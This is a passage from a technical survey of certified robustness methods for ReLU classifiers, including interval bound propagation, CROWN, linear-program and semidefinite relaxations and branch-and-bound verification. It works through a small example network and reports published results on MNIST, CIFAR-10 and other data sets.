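The first sum covers the constants $b$ of all affine layers, and $\hat\nu_{\text{in}}$ contains the numbers for the input features. The term with ε is the same penalty that an attacker with a budget for each feature imposes on a linear classifier. The last sum, which is never positive, accounts for the height of each triangle's top edge above zero at $s=0$.

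In the example network, the pass starts with $\nu=-1$ at the margin. Both activations have weight −1, so $\hat\nu=1$ for each. The slope $u/(u-l)$ is one half, so $\nu=\tfrac12$ at each unit's input. This gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$ at the first feature and $\tfrac12-\tfrac12=0$ at the second. With $x=(0,0)$ and ε = 1, the bound is $2.5-1-2\times\tfrac12-2\times\tfrac12=-0.5$. This equals the optimum of the linear program because no $\hat\nu$ is negative, so the choice of α doesn't matter.

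In general, optimizing every $\alpha$ recovers the linear program's optimum. Wong and Kolter skip this optimization and set $\alpha=u/(u-l)$, which makes the whole backward pass linear. The bound may be somewhat looser, but it is still valid.

#### Where the limits come from

The pass needs a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the input to every hidden unit. For a first-layer unit with weights $w$ and constant $b$, these are exactly $w\cdot x+b\pm\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. Each second-layer unit's input is the output of a smaller network, so applying the dual bound to that network, once for each limit, gives $l$ and $u$. The third layer's limits are computed in the same way using those of the first two, and so on.

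This step takes the most computation, because it needs one pass for every input feature and another for every unstable unit. Wong and Kolter took about five hours to train a small convolutional network on MNIST for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) on one graphics card. They estimated that this was roughly 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

Training reduces the number of unstable units. In the finished MNIST network, few units in any layer were unstable, and about 90% of the units in the third layer were always inactive. With fewer unstable units, the bound takes less computation. It is also tighter, because the relaxation is exact for stable units. On this network the dual bound was very close to the optimum of the linear program, and much closer than on random or ordinarily trained networks.

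#### The first results

Wong and Kolter trained networks on the data sets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), HAR (human activity) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The true robust error lies between the values in the last two columns of the table, because the attack gives a lower limit and the bound gives an upper limit.

| Data set and ε | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, certified training | Error under gradient attack | Bound on robust error |
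|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.07% | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | 9.36% | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR, 0.05 | 4.95% | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 16.01% | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

For the ordinarily trained MNIST network, the bound was 100%, so no test image was proven robust. Certified training brought the bound to within 1.7 percentage points of the attack's result. The gap was 0.4 points on HAR and about 7 on SVHN. Certified training also raised the clean error, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST. At the time, the only other certified result on MNIST at this ε was a bound of 35%, from a semidefinite relaxation limited to two-layer networks.

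The same bounds can screen new inputs whose true label is unknown. The screen computes a lower bound on the margin of the predicted class over each other class, and flags the input unless all these bounds are positive. If they are, the network gives the same label to every input within ε, including the original that an attacker may have started from. The screen therefore catches every successful attack within ε on an input that the network had classified correctly, but it also flags some unaltered inputs.

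### Interval bound propagation

A much cheaper method keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. For a layer whose inputs have centres μ and radii $r$, so that each lies between $\mu-r$ and $\mu+r$, the outputs of an affine layer have

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to the two limits gives the limits of its output. This is interval bound propagation (IBP).

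In the example network, both features have centre 0 and radius 1, so both sums have centre 0 and radius 2. Their ReLU outputs lie between 0 and 2, with centre 1 and radius 1. The margin has centre $2.5-1-1=0.5$ and radius 2, so its lower bound is −1.5. IBP treats the two outputs as independent, but both can reach 2 only if $x_1+x_2=2$ and $x_1-x_2=2$, which requires $x_1=2$, outside the attacker's set. Affine layers therefore loosen the IBP bound even though each single interval is exact, because the intervals do not record which values can occur together.

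Layerwise bounds get looser with depth. Wong and Kolter tried them on a random network with four hidden layers of 100 units. At ε = 0.05, one of its two outputs actually ranged from 1.81 to 1.85, but the layerwise bounds were −11.68 and 13.47. They concluded that such bounds were of no particular use for robust classification.

Gowal and colleagues showed later in 2018 that this conclusion does not hold for networks trained with IBP. The radii enter the training loss, so training favours weights that keep them small. To measure how loose the IBP bound remained, they compared it with the result of an exact verifier, which ran for up to ten minutes per image and switched to a linear program if it timed out. For their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the upper bound on robust error was 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the verifier. The gap was larger for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with bounds of 55.88% and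 49.98%.

IBP takes about as much computation as two forward passes because it needs two matrix products per affine layer. For a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per epoch for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven attack steps, and two minutes for a version of Wong and Kolter's method sped up with random projections. IBP's speed let them train a network on ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels and sorted into 1,000 classes. The network's robust error at ε = 1/255 was provably at most 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. But its clean error was 84.04%, so the experiment mainly showed that IBP could run at that size.

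Gowal and colleagues also tightened the bound on the margin between the true class and a rival by merging the subtraction of their scores into the last affine layer. Suppose the true class has the score $a+0.5$ and the rival has the score $a$, where the activation $a$ lies between 0 and 2. Bounding the scores separately allows the true class to be at 0.5 while the rival is at 2, which gives a margin of −1.5. Subtracting the two rows of weights first cancels $a$, and the margin is exactly 0.5. This takes little extra computation and brought a small but consistent improvement.

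### Linear bounds carried backwards

CROWN, a method of Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, places each unstable unit between two straight lines and works back from the margin to the input. If a unit's output lowers the margin, the method replaces the output with its upper line, the top edge of the triangle. If it raises the margin, the method uses a lower line, $a\ge\alpha s$. The bound is then a linear function of the previous layer's outputs, and the same replacement continues until only the input is left. In the example network,

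$$m\ \ge\ 2.5-\frac{(x_1+x_2)+2}{2}-\frac{(x_1-x_2)+2}{2}\ =\ 0.5-x_1\ \ge\ -0.5.$$

The terms in $x_2$ cancel because the calculation keeps the link between the units and their shared inputs, which IBP discards.

Wong and Kolter's backward pass is the special case in which the lower line is parallel to the upper one. Several groups arrived at these relaxations independently. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) puts them in a common notation. In that notation, Wong and Kolter's relaxation is the same as the one used by DeepZ, Fast-Lin and Neurify, and CROWN's is the same as DeepPoly's.

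CROWN adapts the lower line to each unit. The area between the line and the ReLU is

$$\tfrac12\big(\alpha\,l^2+(1-\alpha)\,u^2\big),$$

which is linear in α and therefore smallest at 0 or 1. CROWN takes α = 1 if $u\ge|l|$ and α = 0 otherwise. For a unit with limits −1 and 3, the area is 0.5 for α = 1, 1.5 for the parallel line with slope 3/4, and 4.5 for α = 0.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues measured the effect by the certified radius, the largest ε at which the bounds still prove that a network's prediction cannot change to a randomly chosen target class. On two large networks, the average radius was 19% to 26% larger than with parallel lines, and the computation took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long. With a limit on the change to each pixel, the average on MNIST rose from 0.0082 to 0.0100, which is still small, a tenth of the ε for which Wong and Kolter had trained. The method also works for other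 activation functions, such as the sigmoid, if one can find a line above and a line below the curve between the limits.

The smallest area does not always give the best bound. Suppose the margin is the output of that unit, and its input can take any value between its limits of −1 and 3. The true minimum is 0. The lower line with slope 1 gives −1, the line parallel to the upper one gives −0.75, and the line with slope 0 gives the exact answer, as does IBP. A sloping lower line allows negative outputs, which a ReLU never produces. The linear program excludes them because it applies $a\ge0$ and $a\ge s$ together, so with the same limits it is never looser than IBP, whereas CROWN can be looser, as can Wong and Kolter's fixed choice of α.

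IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN on real networks too. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer MNIST network with IBP and bounded its robust error in three ways. At ε = 0.3, the bound was 10.68% with IBP, 65.26% with CROWN and 97.77% with Wong and Kolter's relaxation. CROWN is therefore tighter than IBP on most networks, especially those not trained with IBP, but not on all of them. Jovanović and colleagues note that strict orderings between relaxations can be proved for only a few pairs.

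#### A cheaper hybrid

CROWN needs limits for every hidden unit, and it runs a backward pass from each one to find them. For $L$ layers of $n$ units, Zhang, Chen and colleagues estimate that this takes as much computation as about $Ln$ forward passes, or about 7,000 for seven layers of 1,024 units. Their hybrid, CROWN-IBP, takes the limits of the hidden units from IBP and runs the backward pass only for the margins. The computation for that pass is proportional to the number of classes, so it equals about ten forward passes on MNIST or CIFAR-10. On a small MNIST network, Wong and Kolter's method took 8 times as long as CROWN-IBP and used 4 times as much memory, even with random projections.

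| Method | Limits on hidden units | Approximate cost in forward passes | Worst margin in the example network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact verification | tightened case by case | exponential in the worst case | 0.5 |
| Triangle relaxation, full linear program | any valid limits | a linear program per rival class | −0.5 |
| Dual network, CROWN | backward passes from each unit | layers × units per layer | −0.5 |
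| CROWN-IBP | intervals | number of classes | −0.5 |
| IBP | intervals | 2 | −1.5 |

All the methods with linear bounds give the same result on the example because its only hidden layer has exact limits and both activations lower the margin. In deeper networks, the interval limits in CROWN-IBP widen from layer to layer, which makes its linear bounds looser than those of full CROWN.

### From margins to a training loss

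Cross-entropy depends on the scores only through the margins. If $m_j$ is the margin over rival class $j$, one can write it, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, do, in the form

$$\mathcal L=\ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-m_j}\Big).$$

Each term grows as its margin shrinks. At every point of the perturbation set, $m_j$ is at least its lower bound $\underline z_j$, so

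$$\max_{x'\in U(x)}\mathcal L\ \le\ \ln\Big(1+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{-\underline z_j}\Big).$$

Wong and Kolter's proof also covers the hinge and zero-one losses, which, like cross-entropy, depend only on differences between scores and never fall when an incorrect class's score rises. It does not cover squared error between the scores and fixed targets, because adding the same amount to every score changes that loss but not the differences between scores.

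For the example network with two classes, the loss is 0.08 at the nominal input and 0.47 at the true worst margin of 0.5. The loss rises to 0.97 with the triangle bound and to 1.70 with the interval bound.

With more than two classes, the certified loss can exceed the robust loss even if every margin bound is exact. Suppose the attacker controls one number $t$ between −1 and 1, and the margins over two rivals are $1.5+t$ and $1.5-t$. Each has a minimum of 0.5, so the certified loss is 0.79. But the attacker can't reach both minima with the same $t$, so the robust loss is 0.52. This gap does not affect certification, which only requires each margin's lower bound to be positive.

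A certified loss below ln 2 is a certificate, because the sum of the exponentials is then less than 1, so every $\underline z_j$ must be positive. Minimising the upper bound guarantees only that the robust loss is no higher than the bound. Another classifier may have a lower robust loss and a looser bound, so minimising the bound does not necessarily minimise the robust loss, contrary to what Zhang, Chen and colleagues state.

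### The training loop

At each step, the learner takes a batch of examples, propagates the bounds for the current ε and computes the loss from the resulting margins. It then differentiates through the whole calculation, including the bounds on the hidden units, and updates the weights. Training with the final ε from the start often fails because the bounds of an untrained network are very loose. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that pure IBP training frequently diverges.

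The usual remedy is to begin with a small ε and raise it slowly. At ε = 0, the bounds equal the actual margins and the certified loss is ordinary cross-entropy. Wong and Kolter found that training on MNIST at ε = 0.1 got stuck from some random starting weights. Training converged from all of those weights when ε started at 0.05 and rose in equal steps over the first 50 epochs. Gowal and colleagues started from zero and found the gradual increase necessary. They also often trained with a larger ε than the one they tested, such as 0.4 for a test at 0.3, because the resulting networks did better on new images.

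The learner also mixes in the loss on unaltered inputs:

$$\kappa\,\mathcal L(\text{clean})+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L(\text{certified}).$$

Gowal and colleagues start with κ = 1 and reduce it to 1/2. The mixture is not always an upper bound on the robust loss. If the margin bound in the example network were exact, the mixture with κ = 1/2 would be 0.28, less than the robust loss of 0.47. The certificates are still valid because the tester recomputes the bounds for the trained network. Within this framework, Gowal and colleagues obtained better certified accuracy with cross-entropy than with a hinge loss on each margin.

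Zhang, Chen and colleagues add a second mixture, inside the certified loss. They use

$$(1-\beta)\,\underline z_{\text{IBP}}+\beta\,\underline z_{\text{CROWN-IBP}}$$

as the bound on the margins, which is valid because a weighted average of two lower bounds is itself a lower bound. In most of their experiments, β falls from 1 to 0 as ε grows. The linear bounds stabilise the early phase, and intervals alone finish the training, since tighter relaxations often train worse networks, as Jovanović and colleagues also observed.

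With the same large network and the same κ schedules, CROWN-IBP lowered the certified error on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 by about three to four percentage points compared with IBP. The choice of κ mattered about as much. CROWN-IBP had a certified error of 66.94% and a clean error of 54.02% without the clean loss, compared with 69.55% and 45.47% when κ fell from 1 to 1/2. It was also less sensitive to the schedule than IBP, which failed to converge on some of the tested architectures when ε rose quickly and there was no clean loss.

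At ε = 2/255 they kept β = 1 throughout and reported 46.03%, down from Gowal and colleagues' 55.88%. Part of this much larger improvement comes from the test, because each figure uses the bound that matches its training method. The exact verifier had already lowered Gowal and colleagues' figure to 49.98% for the same network.

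## How much tighter can a convex bound be made?

Under the triangle relaxation, the total output of the example network's two hidden units can reach 3, although the true maximum is 2. Since 3 is the optimum of the linear program, better dual multipliers or slopes can't lower it. A tighter bound requires a different relaxation, which usually takes more computation.

### The single-neuron barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured how much this limit matters for trained networks. Their framework covers every method that relaxes each activation separately, bounding its output below by a convex function and above by a concave one. These methods include IBP, Wong and Kolter's dual network, CROWN and DeepPoly. For a ReLU, the tightest two functions form the triangle, so the linear program with triangles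 gives the tightest bound in the framework, provided it also uses the tightest available bounds on each unit's input.

Salman and colleagues prove that taking the dual of the exact problem, without relaxing it first, gives the same bound as the triangle relaxation. The dual replaces each of the network's equations with a linear penalty for violating it, which splits the problem into a separate one for each unit. Each of these has a linear objective, whose minimum over the triangle is the same as over the bent line inside it.

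To compute the best bound, Salman and colleagues solved two linear programs for every hidden unit, one for each limit on its input, and then one for each rival class. They ran these in parallel on 1,000 CPU nodes, and all their experiments took more than 22 CPU-years. The table gives some of their results for an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The lower limit on the robust error comes from an attack or an exact verifier. The verifier, a mixed-integer program, was limited to an hour per problem, so its lower and upper limits differ where it ran out of time.

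| Training and ε | Clean error | Lower limit on robust error | Upper limit, exact verifier | Upper limit, best linear program | Upper limit, Wong and Kolter's dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial, 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Certified, 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Certified, 0.3 | 39.22% | 59.85% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

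For the adversarially trained network, the best linear program lowered the bound by about 10 percentage points but left a bound gap of at least 27 points. For the network with certified training at ε = 0.1, the gap fell from 3.9 to 2.8 points. The gap nearly vanished at ε = 0.3, where the network misclassified 39% of the unaltered images.

Salman and colleagues also looked for the smallest successful attack on each of ten images. On MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest attack they found was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the linear programs could certify. With certified training, the ratio was below 1.5. The attack can miss the smallest successful change, which may explain part of this gap, and ten images are a small sample. But the mixed-integer results confirm that much of the looseness comes from the relaxation.

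### Why separate triangles lose so much

In the example network, one optimum of the linear program is $x=(1,0)$, where each unit receives a weighted sum of 1 and its triangle allows an output of 1.5. Every point on the top edge of a triangle is a weighted average of the edge's two ends. For the first unit, the output of 1.5 comes from putting weight 3/4 on the input $(1,1)$, where the unit outputs 2, and weight 1/4 on $(-1,-1)$, where it outputs 0. The weighted average of those two inputs is $(0.5,0.5)$, not $(1,0)$. The second unit reaches 1.5 with the same weights on $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, whose weighted average is $(0.5,-0.5)$. Both mixtures satisfy the linear program because it requires only that the average weighted sum be 1, so the relaxed attacker in effect submits a different set of inputs to each unit.

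Salman and colleagues point out that this error grows in deeper networks, because loose bounds in an early layer loosen the bounds in every later layer.

### The semidefinite relaxation

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, constrain all the units jointly. An output $z$ equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ exactly when

$$z\ge0,\qquad z\ge s,\qquad z(z-s)=0.$$

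The last condition makes $z$ either 0 or $s$, and the other two make it the larger of these. Limits on the input can also be written as quadratic constraints, since $-1\le x_1\le1$, for example, is the same as $x_1^2\le1$.

Let $v$ be the vector containing the number 1, all the inputs and all the activations, and let $P=vv^{\top}$ be the matrix of their pairwise products. Every constraint is linear in the entries of $P$. $P$ also has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning $q^{\top}Pq\ge0$ for every vector $q$. Only the rank condition is not convex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints on a positive semidefinite matrix. Solvers can find its optimum in polynomial time.

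For the example network, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the activations, $s=z_1+z_2$ their sum and $d=z_1-z_2$ their difference. The conditions $z_1^2=(x_1+x_2)z_1$ and $z_2^2=(x_1-x_2)z_2$ add up to

$$\tfrac12(s^2+d^2)=x_1s+x_2d.$$

In the relaxation, matrix entries replace the products. Write $a^2$ and $b^2$ for the values that replace $s^2$ and $d^2$. Because the matrix is positive semidefinite, the value for $x_1s$ is at most the square root of the value for $x_1^2$ times $a$, and so at most $a$. In the same way, the value for $x_2d$ is at most $b$. Therefore $a^2+b^2\le2a+2b$, or

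$$(a-1)^2+(b-1)^2\le2.$$

The largest possible $a$ is $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$, and the value for $s$ can't exceed $a$. The worst margin is therefore at least $2.5-2.41\approx0.09$, which is positive. So the semidefinite relaxation proves robustness in this case, which the triangle relaxation can't do.

The bound of 2.41 is attainable within the relaxation because, without the rank condition, the constraints need to hold only on average. A positive semidefinite $P$ contains the average products of some random mixture of vectors. In the solution that attains the bound, the attacker submits $(1,1)$ half the time and $(1,-1)$ the other half. The true activations are 2 and 0 for the first input and 0 and 2 for the second. The relaxation allows about 1.71 and 0.71 for the first and 0.71 and 1.71 for the second, so the sum is 2.41 for both. For the first unit, $z_1^2$ is 2.91 on the first input and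 0.50 on the second, while $(x_1+x_2)z_1$ is 3.41 and 0. The two quantities differ on each input, but both average 1.71, so they satisfy the relaxed constraint.

Unlike the triangles, the semidefinite relaxation makes all the units share one mixture of inputs, but it is not always tighter. For a single unit with limits −1 and 3 and an input of 0, the triangle allows an output of at most 0.75, while the semidefinite relaxation allows 0.87.

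The semidefinite bound's advantage over the linear program grows with the size of the layer. Raghunathan and colleagues considered $m$ hidden units with $d$ inputs between −1 and 1 and random weights of +1 or −1. The linear program's bound on the total activation is at least $md/2$, because every unit has limits of $\pm d$ and its triangle allows an activation of $d/2$ even when all inputs are zero. With high probability, the semidefinite bound is at most a constant times $m\sqrt d+d\sqrt m$. The true maximum also grows at this rate, since a random input with entries of ±1 gives a total of order $m\sqrt d$, and matching each entry to the sign of its total weight gives at least order $d\sqrt m$. On these random networks, the semidefinite bound therefore overestimates the maximum by at most a constant factor, while the linear program overestimates it by a factor that grows without limit as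 $m$ and $d$ increase together.

#### Results on trained networks

Raghunathan and colleagues tested the relaxation on three MNIST networks trained without it, using 1,000 test images and ε = 0.1. They compared it with the triangle relaxation and with an older semidefinite bound on the network's gradient, which works only for two-layer networks. The older bound had produced the 35% result that preceded Wong and Kolter's.

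| Network | Error under attack | Semidefinite bound | Triangle bound | Gradient bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with the gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Two layers, trained by Wong and Kolter's method | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Four layers, adversarial training | 9% | 18% | 100% | not applicable |

The triangle bound was useful only for the network trained with it. On a typical image, 20% of that network's hidden units could switch between active and inactive, compared with 75% in the network trained with the gradient bound. The semidefinite bound gave useful results for all three networks.

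The comparison on the four-layer network understates what the triangle relaxation can certify, because both relaxations took their limits on the hidden units from interval arithmetic, which is loose in deep networks. Salman and colleagues' best linear program, with its own limits, certified 38% of images for their adversarially trained network at the same ε, though that network was smaller. The semidefinite relaxation also depends on the interval limits. It certified fewer than 10% of the images when Raghunathan and colleagues left out the constraints that these limits place on the squares of the hidden activations.

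Some of the remaining gap between 9% and 18% may be real vulnerability. Under the gradient attack, the average margin was 1.2 on images the relaxation could not certify and 4.5 on images it could. A stronger attack might therefore succeed on some of the uncertified images.

### When the semidefinite bound is exact

If the relaxed problem has a unique solution and that solution has rank one, the bound is exact and the matrix contains the worst attack. Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, works out when this happens for a modified attacker. This attacker looks for the smallest Euclidean change to the input that brings the last hidden layer's outputs within a distance ρ of a chosen target, whether or not this causes an error.

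Suppose the network is a single ReLU unit with input −1, and the target output is 1. For ρ = 0.8, the output must be at least 0.2, so the attacker has to raise the input by 1.2. The relaxation gives a lower bound of only 1.04. Zhang's theorem shows that for this unit the bound is exact when ρ is below 0.5 or at least 1, and loose in between. When ρ is at least 1, the original output of 0 is already within ρ of the target, so the attacker doesn't need to change the input.

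For a whole hidden layer, Zhang proves that the relaxation is exact under similar conditions. Either the original input must already meet the requirement, or ρ must be small compared with the smallest component of the target and the original input must not be too far from producing that target. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary misclassification, which corresponds to the limit in which ρ and the distance to the target both become infinite. Zhang reports that the relaxation is often loose for ordinary attacks. It is also loose for the example network, which has just one hidden layer and a semidefinite bound of 2.41 instead of 2.

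The relaxation is exact less often in networks with more layers. Applying a ReLU twice gives the same output as applying it once, so adding a second ReLU directly after the first doesn't change the attack. But it does change the relaxation, because the target must then be met through a second set of averaged constraints, which are easier to satisfy. In Zhang's experiments with a convolutional MNIST network, the relaxation was always exact for the first layer alone and never exact for two or more layers.

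#### What it costs

The matrix has a row and a column for every input and every hidden activation, so its number of entries grows with the square of the number of units, whereas the number of variables in the linear program grows only in proportion to it. For the four-layer network, the matrix is 1,135 by 1,135 and has about 645,000 distinct entries. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with 5 minutes for the linear program. The standard solvers could not handle convolutional networks.

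Zhang avoids the full matrix with a method that stores only two numbers per unit. It represents $P$ as $vv^{\top}+v'v'^{\top}$ and searches for the vectors $v$ and $v'$ by local optimisation. If the entries of $v'$ for the inputs are all zero when the search finishes, the solution has rank one and is globally optimal. The method took 15 to 60 minutes per case on the convolutional network. A general solver took 5 to 20 minutes on a network with three layers of 50 units and images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels.

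However, the method is of little use when the relaxation is loose, because a local optimum of the factorised problem gives no certificate. Stopping early also gives no certificate, since only a feasible point of the dual is sure to give a valid bound. For ordinary attacks, Zhang had to go back to the general solver and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units.

### Keeping track of the inputs

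A relaxation can also get past the barrier without relating units to each other. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation relating a unit's output to its weighted sum, but a tighter one exists that relates the output to the unit's individual inputs. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops relaxations of this kind.

In the example network, the first unit satisfies

$$z_1\le1+x_1\qquad\text{and}\qquad z_1\le1+x_2,$$

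because neither feature exceeds 1 and the right-hand sides are never negative. The top edge of the triangle is $z_1\le(x_1+x_2+2)/2$, the average of these two inequalities, so it is weaker than having both. The second unit satisfies $z_2\le1-x_2$ for the same reason. Adding this to $z_1\le1+x_2$ gives $z_1+z_2\le2$, the exact maximum. The inequalities rule out the mixtures that made the triangles loose, because a mixture now has to agree with $x$ in every feature instead of only in the sum.

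A unit with more inputs has many such inequalities. Let its weights $w_i$ be non-negative and its inputs lie between $l_i$ and $u_i$. For every subset $I$ of the inputs,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_i w_ix_i\Big)\ \le\ \sum_{i\in I}w_i(x_i-l_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{i\in I}w_il_i+\sum_{i\notin I}w_iu_i\Big).$$

This holds because raising the inputs outside $I$ to their upper limits can only increase the left side, and adding a non-negative amount to a ReLU's input raises its output by at most that amount. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets, about $10^{30}$ for $n=100$. A solver can't list all the inequalities, but it can solve the linear program with a few of them, look for another that the solution violates, add it and solve again.

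*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reports a large improvement on a standard set of verification problems. Its fast algorithm, which propagates bounds instead of solving linear programs, did better than the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

### Grouping units together

Relaxing each unit separately can still be loose, even when the relaxation takes all of the unit's inputs into account. With two more units, $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1+x_2)$, the example's four outputs add up to $|x_1+x_2|+|x_1-x_2|$, which equals twice the larger of $|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ and so is at most 2. But at $x=(0,0)$, each single-neuron relaxation allows an output of 1. For the first unit, this comes from averaging the outputs at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and for the second, from averaging those at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The total is 4, the same as with triangles. The semidefinite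 relaxation gives $2\sqrt2\approx2.83$, because its lifted squares of $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ can't add up to more than 4.

A multi-neuron relaxation uses the convex hull of the inputs and outputs of several units together, so all the units in a group must share one mixture. Every point in the joint hull of the two original units satisfies $z_1+z_2\le1+x_1$, which gives the exact maximum of 2 for the original network. For the two new units, the corresponding bound is $1-x_1$. Adding the two inequalities limits the total for all four units to 2, which is again exact.

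The result depends on which units are grouped together. If each unit is grouped with its opposite, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1-x_2)$, the bound stays at 4. The result also depends on how the relaxation constrains the group's inputs. If the only constraints were that $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ each lie between −2 and 2, every pair of values in that square would be allowed, so the joint hull of the original two units would be no smaller than two separate triangles.

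Trying every group soon takes too much computation. A layer of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. The hull for each group also becomes more complicated, because it has to contain the points from every on-off pattern, and $k$ units can have up to $2^k$ patterns.

The convex hull of the whole network's inputs and outputs would give the exact answer, so we can't expect to compute it efficiently in general. Liu, Kronqvist and Oliveira (2026), in *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation*, construct it for networks whose weights after the first layer are non-negative, which makes the output a convex function of the input. The lower side of the hull is the function itself, and the values at the corners of the input box determine the upper side. The total activation in the example network is such a function. It equals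 2 at $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ and 0 at the other two corners, so its maximum is 2. But a box in $d$ dimensions has $2^d$ corners, so this construction is impractical when an attacker can change hundreds of pixels.

### Splitting what remains

Branch and bound can reach the exact answer with any of these relaxations, because each split makes some units stable and so removes their relaxation error. An exact formulation of a ReLU network, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives each unstable unit with limits $l$ and $u$ a variable δ that is 1 if the unit is active and 0 otherwise. The output $z$ and the weighted sum $s$ then satisfy

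$$0\le z\le u\,\delta,\qquad 0\le z-s\le -l\,(1-\delta).$$

If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from these inequalities gives exactly the triangle. The mixed-integer program therefore starts from the triangle relaxation and tightens it by fixing one δ at a time.

The example network needs two splits. If the first unit is inactive, the second can output at most 2, so the total is at most 2 and that case is finished. If the first unit is active, the relaxation still allows a total of 3 at $(1,1)$, where the first unit outputs 2 and the second unit's triangle allows 1. Splitting on the second unit as well limits the total to 2 in both resulting cases. The semidefinite relaxation and the inequalities with separate inputs prove robustness for this network without any split. A tighter relaxation reduces the number of cases, but each case takes longer, and the best balance depends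 on the network.

Whether a verifier finishes in time also depends heavily on how the network was trained. Salman and colleagues' mixed-integer solver finished within the one-hour limit on networks with certified training but ran out of time on those with ordinary or adversarial training. Verifiers have since improved, and De Palma describes current ones as branch-and-bound systems that run specialised relaxations on hardware accelerators. As of 2026, they still fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time.

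The table compares the methods by their bounds on the total activation, which never exceeds 2 in either the original example or the four-unit version.

| Method | Two units | Four units | Cost | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | 8 | about two forward passes | training and afterwards |
| Dual network, CROWN | 3 | 4 | backward passes from each unit | training and afterwards |
| Linear program with triangles | 3 | 4 | about 5 minutes per image on a small network | afterwards |
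| Single-neuron hull with all inputs | 2 | 4 | up to $2^n$ inequalities per unit, added as needed | afterwards |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | 2.83 | about 25 minutes per image on a small network | afterwards |
| Multi-neuron hull | 2 | 2, with the right pairs | grows steeply with group size | afterwards |
| Branch and bound | 2 | 2 | exponential in the worst case | afterwards |

The semidefinite relaxation is looser than the single-neuron hulls with two units and tighter with four, so neither is better in general.

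The slower methods take too long to use in training. At 25 minutes per image, a single pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images would take almost three years on Raghunathan and colleagues' four-core machine. Even the plain linear program would need about seven months. Training with the older gradient bound does use semidefinite programming, but that bound covers the whole input space at once, so the learner doesn't have to solve a new program for each image.

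## Does a loose relaxation limit which classifiers can be learned?

The interval and linear bounds that are fast enough for training can be very loose for a given network. But training also determines the network, so a loose bound limits what can be learned only if it is loose for every network that computes the desired function or a close approximation of it.

Networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. For example, both

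$$1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\big)$$

equal 1 for $x\le0$, fall in a straight line to 0 at $x=1$ and stay there. If $x$ lies between 0 and 2, the true outputs range from 0 to 1. IBP gives limits of −1 and 2 for the first network because it treats the two units as independent. In the second network, the inner unit's output lies between 0 and 2, so 1 minus that output lies between −1 and 1. The outer ReLU cuts off the negative part, which leaves the exact range.

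### Tight interval bounds for any continuous function

Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that a network with tight interval bounds always exists, up to a small error. Let $f$ be a continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and choose any δ > 0. Then there is a ReLU network $n$ such that, for every box $B$ in this set, the interval $n^\sharp(B)$ that IBP computes satisfies

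$$[\,l+\delta,\ u-\delta\,]\ \subseteq\ n^\sharp(B)\ \subseteq\ [\,l-\delta,\ u+\delta\,],$$

where $l$ and $u$ are the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on $B$. If the box is a single point, this is the classical universal approximation theorem, which says that networks can approximate any continuous function.

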